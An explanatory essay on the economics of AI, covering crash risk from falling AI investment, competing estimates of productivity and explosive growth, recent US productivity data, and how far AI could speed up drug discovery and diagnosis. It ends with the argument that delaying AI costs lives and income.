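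If AI investment and share prices both fell sharply, the lost demand could cancel most of a normal year's US growth. Citadel Securities put AI investment at about $650 billion, or 2 percent of US GDP, in early 2026. If it halved, demand would fall by up to 1 percent of GDP, though foreign chipmakers would bear part of the loss. Falling share prices would also reduce consumption. Patterson and Thakker estimate that a $2.25 trillion rise in the value of Nvidia and four other technology companies in 2025 would add $63 billion to $112 billion to consumer spending. If a $5 trillion fall had a proportional effect, spending would drop by $140 billion to $250 billion, or 0.4 to 0.8 percent of GDP.

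The IMF (2025) compared the AI boom with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when optimism about the internet also pushed up share prices and investment. The economy's dependence on AI investment has since become more visible. In July 2026 the IMF described this investment as a cushion for a world economy hurt by war in the Middle East (Asoodani, 2026). A crash would remove that cushion, and governments with high debts would have less room to respond.

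Slower progress could itself set off the crash. Much of what investors have paid for AI companies depends on systems that do not exist yet, so if a government suddenly slowed development, those companies would lose value. Owners of existing data centres might gain, since their equipment would take longer to become outdated, but slower adoption would hurt them because they need paying customers to repay their loans. A slowdown announced well in advance would do less damage, because investors could scale back projects before borrowing for them.

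## How much faster AI could make the economy grow

AI can raise incomes by doing existing work more cheaply and by speeding up research. The savings from cheaper work stop growing once firms have handed over the tasks AI does well, so they mainly raise the level of income. Faster research could raise the long-run growth rate, since some discoveries help people make or pay for the next ones. Estimates run from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to growth that accelerates without limit, and most of that range comes from disagreement about research.

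### Doing existing work more cheaply

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives one of the lowest estimates. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the productivity gain from cheaper tasks equals their share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving. For example, if bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of all costs and becomes 25 percent cheaper, total costs fall by 0.5 percent.

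Acemoglu explains his inputs in an op-ed, *Don't Believe the AI Hype*. Studies of people using ChatGPT for simple writing tasks, and of customer service staff using AI assistants, suggest that AI cuts labour costs by 27 percent. Labour is only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent. He estimates that AI will affect 4.6 percent of tasks:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

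Total factor productivity therefore ends up 0.66 percent higher after ten years. On an income of $50,000, that is $330 a year.

The 4.6 percent is the product of two estimates Acemoglu uses, that AI could do or help with about 20 percent of work and that firms would find it profitable for only about 23 percent of that within ten years. Moderate changes to all the inputs make a large difference. If AI could help with half of all work, firms found it profitable for half of that and costs fell by 27 percent, the gain would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.27 = 6.75 percent, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

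Other economists have in effect made such changes. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) keeps Acemoglu's method but includes more occupations and bases the speed of adoption on how fast the web and cloud computing spread. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) lists the Penn Wharton result along with several others. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel get a much larger gain by varying how fast firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, who allow for sectors that use little AI, get a result in between.

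| Estimate | Extra productivity growth a year, in percentage points | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | about 0.15 | 1.5% |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | 0.25 to 0.6 | 2.5% to 6.2% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 | 5.1% to 13.8% |

Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low because it uses cost savings from AI tools of 2023 or earlier, which could do far less than those of late 2026. The gain in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario is 3.2 percent in under four years. But even the larger gains in the table raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate. In the Penn Wharton projection, the gain grows from 1.5 percent in 2035 to only 3.7 percent in 2075.

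Hulten's theorem also works best for small changes to an economy that otherwise stays the same. The essay *contra acemoglu on ai*, posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out its most important channels, above all research. It suggests that even a moderate shift towards computing in research could double productivity growth.

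### Speeding up research

Over the long run, incomes grow because people find better ways to make things. Any number of firms can use the same idea at once, while only one can use a given machine. But new ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady pace because companies kept hiring more researchers.

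A simple formula describes this:

growth rate of technology = c × research capacity ÷ A^b

Here A is the level of technology, c is a constant, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If people do all the research, capacity can't grow much faster than the number of researchers for long. If AI does it, capacity also rises with technology, because better technology means better AI and more computers to run it on. If capacity rises in proportion to A^a, the formula becomes:

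growth rate of technology = c × A^(a − b)

When a is greater than b, each advance makes the next come faster. When they are equal, growth is steady, and when a is smaller, growth slows unless people add more researchers or computers.

Suppose the first doubling of technology takes ten years, and each further doubling needs twice as much research as the one before.

| Research capacity after each doubling of technology | Years taken by the first four doublings |
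|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 10, 13.3, 17.8, 23.7 |
| 2 times as much | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| 4 times as much | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 |

In the last row, the times never add up to more than 20 years, however many doublings there are, so technology would become infinite within 20 years. Economists call this a singularity. Nothing physical can grow to infinity, so growth would speed up until something outside the formula stopped it, such as a shortage of energy or the time needed to build factories.

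Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that such an explosion is possible if AI fully automates both research and the production of goods. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that much less automation may be enough. Its model includes several fields of research that help each other, and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

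Two fields can therefore produce an explosion that neither would produce alone. If each doubling of software quality makes the next one three times as hard but only doubles research capacity, software progress slows. If chips also double in power over the same period, capacity rises fourfold and progress speeds up. In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues matched to trends in AI progress, a singularity arrives within six years once AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

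Growth could also speed up without any new ideas. Trammell and Korinek find that if machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines, growth would rise dramatically. At present, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, because somebody has to run them. If machines needed no workers and earned 20 percent of their value a year after wear and tear, owners who reinvested half of those earnings would increase the stock of machines, and output with it, by 10 percent a year. This would require robots that can do physical work, not just AI models. Trammell and Korinek say that automating research would speed up this transformation but might not be enough to cause it.

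### How bottlenecks limit growth

Most economists doubt that growth will explode soon, because AI won't speed up every step of production at once. Suppose a company takes ten weeks to develop a new pump, five to design it and five to build and test a prototype. If AI makes the design instant, development takes five weeks, which is twice as fast. Even far better design software couldn't shorten it further, because building and testing the prototype is now the bottleneck.

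If AI removes a share s of the time a process takes, the process becomes 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast. Automating 90 percent makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it 100 times as fast, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few steps. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much an unlimited supply of one product could raise a country's output. If software accounts for 2 percent of GDP and firms can't easily use it in place of other things, an infinite supply would raise output by about 2 percent.

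In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build this into a model of the US economy in which every task is essential, so the scarcest ones limit output, and first use it to explain past growth. Firms switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes afterwards because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year on the same kind of task. They estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines had still improved as they did on the tasks already automated, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

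This history suggests that automating an office task may have a small effect at first, even if the eventual gain is large. But this inference depends on knowing which tasks firms automated and when. Jones and Tonetti got that information by asking ChatGPT's research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic".

In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI instead makes the whole economy develop as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but incomes don't become infinite until about 2060. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites growth of 13 percent in 2040 for this faster case. In both cases most of the acceleration comes late, because an explosion requires AI to remove the last bottlenecks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives an example of a bottleneck in research, where computers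 do calculations almost instantly but people still decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test.

Critics mostly accept that bottlenecks exist but expect AI to remove them sooner. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

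AI could automate work faster than the computer industry's history suggests, so explosive growth before 2060 is possible. That growth would still depend on work that AI has barely begun to do, such as building power stations, running physical experiments and repairing equipment. Progress in robotics is therefore at least as useful for predicting explosive growth as progress in writing code.

### What economists and forecasters expect

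Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public to forecast the US economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Participants gave forecasts for the future they expected and for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows the median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

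| Group | 2025–2029, expected | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, expected | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The expected 2.5 percent annual growth is higher than typical official and private forecasts of about 2.0 percent for the next several years and 1.7 percent for the long run. Experts expect growth of around 4 percent by mid-century if AI progresses rapidly. After 25 years, an economy growing 4 percent a year would be 44 percent larger than one growing 2.5 percent, but 4 percent is still far from explosive growth.

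Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent probability. The survey closed four months before Amodei reported that AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies, so some participants might now choose a higher figure. That alone would not change their growth forecasts much, because Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Economists were also far less certain about growth under rapid progress. Their median range for the late 2040s is 1 to 7 percent a year, with a one-in-ten chance that growth is lower and a one-in-ten chance that it is higher.

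Only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and region had little effect on the main results, but people willing to spend that long on such questions may still hold unusual views.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider explosive growth much more likely, putting the odds at about 50 percent by 2100, provided that AI can broadly replace human labour. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading AI companies. Company staff see new systems first, but they work for firms whose value depends on rapid progress.

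### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

If AI is already speeding up growth, the effect should eventually show in output per hour. The table shows growth in output per hour at US businesses outside farming, from the November release of *Productivity and Costs* by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026).

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to late 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
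| Late 2019 to late 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but only at its long-run average, and its best recent year was 2024. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and BLS often revises its quarterly figures. It raised the second-quarter figure from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

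Total factor productivity, which doesn't rise merely because workers have more equipment, grew just 0.8 percent in 2025. Its growth had slowed for two years in a row, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

Much of the improvement in productivity growth since the 2010s comes from investment. *SF FedViews* (2026), from the San Francisco Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, puts growth in output per hour at 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. That compares with 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3 percent during the technology boom of 1996 to 2004. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports that 1.3 points of the recent 2.5 percent came from more investment and more intensive use of workers and equipment, nearly double their earlier contribution. They therefore account for roughly 0.6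 points of the one-point increase. Some of this investment went into data centres, so spending on AI may have raised productivity before many firms gained much from using it.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes older than generative AI. But they expect AI to have large and lasting effects later. By contrast, the economist Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026) that newly revised national data showed signs of gains from AI, which he had not seen in earlier figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports faster growth in the sector that includes software and online services. Gains from AI would probably appear there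 first, but the timing alone can't show that AI caused the faster growth.

A small effect is about what we'd expect from current AI use. The starting values of Korinek and colleagues imply that by mid-2026 AI had raised productivity by a total of 0.25 to 0.4 percent, or around 0.1 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release. BLS revises its figures by more than that, so nobody could detect such a small effect in them. The data therefore rule out a large acceleration so far, but they can't show whether AI will add a little or a lot in the future.

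The productivity boom of the late 1990s is a reason not to read too much into weak total factor productivity. In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, San Francisco Fed economists find that output per hour also rose ahead of total factor productivity early in that boom, before the full gains became clear.

### How organisations set the pace

Firms often have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed US executives and found that many firms use AI but few use it deeply. The executives believed AI had raised productivity more than their firms' own figures showed. Michael Barr (2026), a Federal Reserve governor, expects firms to need retrained workers, new management practices and costly experiments before they get the full benefit of AI.

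An insurer, for instance, might use AI to assess claims in seconds but still send each one to a committee that meets once a week. A better model won't get customers their money any sooner. To pay them faster, the insurer has to change its rules on who may approve a payment, and perhaps wait for a regulator to agree.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) apply this argument to the whole economy in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those abilities. They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They think AI might automate AI research without this leading to superintelligence. They favour reforming institutions.

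New firms could get around some of these delays. A company that uses AI from the start doesn't have to abolish old committees, and if its costs are much lower, older firms must change or lose customers. This competition doesn't help much where the obstacle is a licence, a court or a planning authority.

If growth depends on how quickly organisations adopt AI, slower AI development would reduce output only a little at first, just as it would prevent few layoffs, whereas slower adoption would reduce output straight away. Automated research may be different. AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it, so slower development would slow that feedback loop almost at once.

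### Benefits that GDP misses

GDP counts what people pay for, so it misses much of what they get free. If someone asks a free chatbot about a rental contract instead of paying a lawyer $300, the lawyer's fee disappears from GDP. If the person spends the $300 on something else, GDP counts that purchase, but it still leaves out the value of the advice. If 100 million Americans each valued such free help at $20 a month, it would be worth $24 billion a year, or less than 0.1 percent of GDP. At $100 a month, it would be worth almost 0.4 percent.

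Better quality is also hard to measure. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because programs now include AI features. If an accounting program costs 10 percent more but saves its users an hour a day, statisticians should count at least part of the higher price as extra output. If they treat it all as inflation, measured growth will be too low. When a business uses the program, some of the benefit still shows up in that firm's own output, but GDP doesn't include the work a family does on its taxes at home.

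The Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the US national accounts, which have no separate entry for AI. Its paper *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* therefore estimates AI's effect indirectly, by industry. The paper's main model links AI to higher productivity, but this result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI came into wide use.

GDP leaves out losses as well, such as the stress of looking for work or the worth people found in a job they can no longer get. The largest benefit it leaves out is probably longer, healthier lives.

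## How much sooner AI could bring cures

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He counts those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he likens to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He has in mind a virtual biologist that chooses experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants and invents new methods, not just a better program for analysing data.

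Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, biologists would have 50 to 100 years' worth of them in 5 to 10 years. He thinks this is possible because the same researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. And since most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could work on many at once.

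These observations have other explanations. A few researchers may keep succeeding because their first success brought them the best laboratories and students, and CRISPR's usefulness is easier to see in hindsight. Amodei calls the factor of ten a guess. He concedes that cell cultures take days or weeks, that human experiments often take years, and that biological data are noisy. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

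### The path from target to patient

Most new drugs start with a target, such as a protein that helps a disease develop. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on it, improve the molecule, and test its safety in cells and animals. Human trials follow in three phases. According to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, Phase 1 tests safety and doses in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 uses 300 to 3,000 patients to test whether the drug works. The FDA or another regulator then decides whether to approve it.

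The times and pass rates in the table come from *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010), which used data from large drug companies.

| Step | Typical time | Share that pass | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 years | 51% | Design molecules and predict which will work |
| Animal and laboratory safety tests | 1 year | 69% | Reject toxic molecules before the tests |
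| Phase 1 | 1.5 years | 54% | Supply safer molecules |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 years | 34% | Supply better targets, choose suitable patients |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 years | 70% | Find patients faster, handle paperwork |
| Approval | 1.5 years | 91% | Help to prepare and review the application |

Drug development takes 13.5 years from start to finish, and about 12 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* (Ramadurai and Banerjee, 2026) similarly puts development at more than 12 years and $2 billion per drug, with almost 90 percent of drugs failing in trials. The FDA's rates imply that fewer succeed, about 6 in 100, mainly because they put the share of drugs passing Phase 3 at only 25 to 30 percent.

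The table starts after a company has chosen a target. Finding one can take decades of basic research, and companies often learn that they chose the wrong one only in Phase 2, when the drug acts on the target as intended but patients don't get better.

So far AI has saved the most time in designing molecules. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI throughout drug discovery, went from a target to a molecule ready for safety tests in about 18 months. Ramadurai and Banerjee say this usually takes three to five years. By the company's own account in *AI Meets IPF*, its projects now take 13 months on average to reach a molecule for human trials.

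AI can do less to speed up the later steps, because a trial that treats patients for a year can't take less than a year. Regulators can use AI to read applications faster, but Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the FDA's leaders has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. Companies usually prepare to manufacture a drug while trials are still running, so manufacturing adds little delay for an ordinary pill, but it can add a lot for a treatment made from each patient's own cells. After that, patients still need a doctor to prescribe the drug and someone to pay for it.

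### Faster discovery compared with fewer failures

Suppose AI cuts the time to find and improve a molecule by 80 percent, from 4.5 years to 0.9, and every other step takes as long as before. The whole process then takes 9.9 years instead of 13.5, so each drug arrives 3.6 years sooner. Even if AI designed the molecule instantly, the process would still take 9 years.

Every drug arrives 3.6 years sooner, but this is a one-time gain. The number of new drugs per year rises temporarily, then returns to its old level unless companies also start more projects. They probably would, because discovery would be cheaper. But each extra candidate needs patients, hospitals and money for its trials, and those would soon run short.

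Suppose discovery takes as long as before, but AI finds better targets and the share of drugs that pass Phase 2 doubles from 34 to 68 percent.

| Drugs left out of 100 that enter Phase 1 | Usual targets | Better targets |
|---|---|---|
| After Phase 1 | 54 | 54 |
| After Phase 2 | 18 | 37 |
| After Phase 3 | 13 | 26 |
| Approved | 12 | 23 |

Better targets don't make any single successful drug faster to develop, but patients wait less because fewer drugs fail before one works. If one new drug for a disease enters trials each year, the first to succeed is on average the ninth with the usual targets and the fourth with better ones. Patients get a working drug about 4.3 years sooner, which is more than they gain from the 80 percent cut in discovery time. The two gains add up to nearly eight years.

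The second gain, a better success rate, also raises the number of drugs approved per year for as long as it lasts. It would help most with diseases for which many companies' drugs have failed, such as Alzheimer's. A higher pass rate in Phase 2 would therefore be the best early sign that AI is bringing cures closer.

### Results of drugs found with AI

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of drugs from AI-focused companies passed Phase 1, compared with a historical average of 40 to 65 percent. About 40 percent passed Phase 2, which is roughly the usual rate, though few drugs had got that far. If 85 percent of drugs passed Phase 1 and the other rates in the first table stayed the same, about 18 in 100 would reach the market instead of 12. This improvement would come from safer molecules, and Phase 1 results are weak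 evidence of whether AI picks better targets.

The strongest case for AI-chosen targets is rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. AI identified the protein the drug blocks and designed the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients received one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on placebo.

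The difference is 119 millilitres, but with so few patients the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −11 to 248, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial mainly tested safety and was too short to show whether patients live longer. Liver damage was among the most common reasons for stopping treatment. A Phase 3 trial with about 320 patients began in September 2026, and its organisers expect the main results in October 2029, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This trial will take about twice as long as Insilico took to get from the target to the molecule.

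By October 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill. At week 16 of two Phase 3 trials, about 70 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that in a direct comparison with Sotyktu, an approved drug that acts on the same protein, 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14 percent on Sotyktu. It also reports that the FDA should decide by mid-March 2027. Side effects were somewhat more common than on placebo. Takeda reports serious ones in 3.0 percent of patients, compared with fewer than 1 percent on placebo.

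These results are good, but AI was only partly responsible for them. Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics simulations and aimed at a known target. Its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and the approval decision will come about seven years later. Zasocitinib controls psoriasis but does not cure it.

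China has gone further. Liu (2026) reported in September, in *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* ("China's first AI-assisted new drug wins approval"), that the country's regulator had conditionally approved a pill for mild and moderate COVID-19. A team at Westlake University had screened 49 billion compounds and found more than 100 promising ones. The researchers used an AI model to choose nine to make and test, and six of those strongly blocked a protein the virus needs to copy itself.

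AI only partly explains why the project took just three and a half years from discovery to the end of trials. The target protein was already well known, and COVID-19 trials are quick because most patients recover within weeks. Pfizer first made its pill against the same protein in July 2020 and received US emergency authorisation 17 months later, helped by its earlier work on the related SARS virus. Huang Jing, one of the Westlake researchers, says AI has cut costs but has not yet transformed drug development as a whole, because companies often use it for only one early step.

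There have also been failures. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an AI-identified drug from Verge Genomics for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that did not get beyond an early trial. Schrödinger, a company that designs drugs by computer, halted a trial in August 2025 after the treatment killed two patients, according to IntuitionLabs. Most drugs fail, so a few failures are weak evidence against AI. The evidence from one promising trial is also weak.

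### AI that diagnoses patients

AI could also help patients get existing treatments. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic AI system, correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of a set of real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. That was more than four times the rate of a group of experienced doctors.

The 21 doctors got only 20 percent of the 304 cases right, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. They were also all generalists, and a real hospital would send many of the hardest cases to specialists.

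If an AI system correctly diagnosed 10 more of every 100 patients in a real hospital, not all 10 would recover because of it. Some would have got the right diagnosis later anyway, and some would have diseases that nobody can treat. Microsoft's test used published case records, so it could not show whether better diagnosis helps patients recover. But hospitals could use better diagnosis without waiting ten years for a new drug, so this benefit depends more on how fast they adopt AI than on further discoveries.

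### Doubts about biology, trials and access

Sceptics point out that drug companies have sped up early discovery before without getting more drugs approved. In the early 2000s, companies learned to test very large numbers of compounds automatically. Ramadurai and Banerjee write that this transformed the search for promising molecules but did not raise approval rates, because many of them were toxic or behaved badly in the body. Dubach makes the same argument about AI in *AI can now design drugs in seconds* and calls Phase 2 trials a wall.

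Liver damage shows why a drug's effects are hard to predict. A drug can harm the liver by breaking down into toxic substances, disrupting the cells' energy supply, blocking the flow of bile or provoking the immune system. Not all of these can be predicted from the molecule's structure alone. Ramadurai and Banerjee propose training AI on several kinds of data at once, including how cells respond to a drug, and having automated laboratories test its predictions and feed the results back to it. Models that combine data in this way predict liver damage better, but predicting whether a patient with Alzheimer's will improve is harder.

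Amodei replies that much of the slowness of trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. Weaker drugs do need larger trials. If half of patients recover without a drug, a trial needs about 1,560 patients per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that raises recovery to 55 percent, but only about 36 per group for one that raises it to 80 percent. He expects highly effective drugs to need about a year from start to finish, and notes that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. If discovery took 0.9 years and everything after it took one, a drug would reach patients in about two years instead of 13.5.

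But small trials miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms 1 in 1,000 patients, researchers have to treat about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. The vaccine trials had tens of thousands of volunteers and took place while the virus was spreading fast, so within months enough people had caught it to show whether the vaccines worked. A drug that prevents dementia would need years of follow-up however well it worked, unless doctors could rely on an early sign such as a blood test result. Amodei hopes AI will find better early signs, especially for testing drugs against ageing. Regulators would first need evidence that a sign predicts who falls ill, and collecting that evidence also takes years.

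A two-year path is plausible for a very effective drug against a disease that progresses quickly, such as an aggressive cancer. The first drugs of their kind for slow diseases or for prevention would more realistically take about ten years in total.

Limited access can delay treatment further. Combination drugs made HIV a manageable disease in rich countries from 1996, but most patients in Africa couldn't get them until well into the 2000s, largely because of the price. Amodei argues that medicine has a better record than most technologies because people generally use drugs once they exist. Faster discovery also helps poorer patients eventually, since a drug that arrives earlier usually loses its patent earlier, and other companies can then sell cheap copies. Public money for treatment would help these patients sooner.

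### What longer life is worth in money

Economists value longer life by what people would give up to have it. In *The Value of Health and Longevity*, Murphy and Topel (2006) express the value of a year of life, in simplified form, as

what the person earns − what the person consumes + (utility of the year ÷ utility of one more dollar)

The last term converts the enjoyment of being alive into dollars. A retired person earns nothing from work, so the first two terms together are negative, but the last usually outweighs them. GDP includes only the person's spending, and even that may replace what heirs would have spent.

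The value of a statistical life can be used to estimate roughly what an extra year of life is worth. Suppose it is $10 million for a 40-year-old who expects to live to 80, and that people discount the future at 3 percent a year. Spread over 40 years, $10 million comes to about $433,000 for each year of life. One more year at age 80 is then worth about $133,000 today, because it is 40 years away. If all 340 million Americans valued the extra year at that amount, it would be worth $45 trillion in total, about 1.4 times annual US GDP. If each person spent $50,000 that year, the spending would be worth only $15,000 per person today.

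Murphy and Topel estimate that longer lives added about $3.2 trillion a year to Americans' wealth between 1970 and 2000, about half of GDP. The gain over the whole period was $95 trillion, or $61 trillion after subtracting the $34 trillion increase in medical spending. They also find that progress against one disease makes progress against others more valuable, because someone who survives a heart attack has more to gain from a cancer drug.

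Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021) apply a similar method to ageing in *The economic value of targeting aging*. They estimate that slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion to the United States, and ten years $367 trillion. Slower ageing is worth more than a cure for any single disease because it reduces many risks at once, whereas a person cured of cancer at 80 may soon develop dementia. They also find that extra years in good health are worth more than extra years in poor health.

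Nobody could pay $367 trillion for ten more years of life, since that is more than ten times annual US GDP. The figure extrapolates from choices about small risks, and people might give up much less for each added year of a very long life than of a slightly longer one. The value of longer life is also not income, so a government can't tax it to support laid-off clerks. But even if the true value were a tenth as large, the ten years would be worth more than a year of US GDP. No one has yet shown that AI can slow ageing in people, so an estimate of AI's benefits has to multiply these sums by the probability that it will.

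### General models and specialised tools

Much of the AI used in drug discovery today is specialised, and slowing the development of the most capable general models could leave it unaffected. The Westlake team built its model for one viral protein. Amodei calls AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a Nobel Prize, a "narrow tool", though he cites it as evidence of what AI can do for biology. Such tools are usually far smaller than the leading general models, so a limit on very large training runs need not affect them. A cap on the supply of computer chips would affect them unless it exempted medical research.

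Amodei's larger prediction depends on general models. A virtual biologist has to read across many fields, notice neglected findings such as CRISPR, plan experiments and work out why some fail, and no protein model does all of that. Microsoft's diagnostic system also relies on general language models. General models may also speed up the development of specialised tools by writing much of their code.

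Faster design of molecules, which saves up to 3.6 years per drug in the earlier example, could therefore mostly continue during a slowdown. It is less clear whether the search for better targets could. Insilico found rentosertib's target with specialised AI, but finding targets for diseases that researchers understand poorly may require the broad reasoning of a general model. If rentosertib and other drugs with AI-chosen targets succeed in Phase 3, the case that specialised tools are enough will be much stronger.

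## What a year of delay costs

If AI would raise incomes and bring cures, slowing it down costs people some of both. The argument from delay turns this into a case against slowing AI:

1. Advanced AI will bring large gains in income and health.
2. Slowing AI by a year postpones those gains by a year.
3. Nobody can repay the people who die or stay poor in the meantime.
4. These losses are larger than the harm that the delay prevents.

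If all four premises are true, slowing AI does more harm than good.

In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", according to Fortune (2023). Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) also quotes him as saying medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and AI could achieve together.

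Barnett makes a more careful case. He would accept a year's delay if it lowered the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. He writes that faster medical progress might have saved nearly a billion people who would die in those ten years. That number looks too high. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million in ten years. An ageing population will raise that total, but probably not to a billion.

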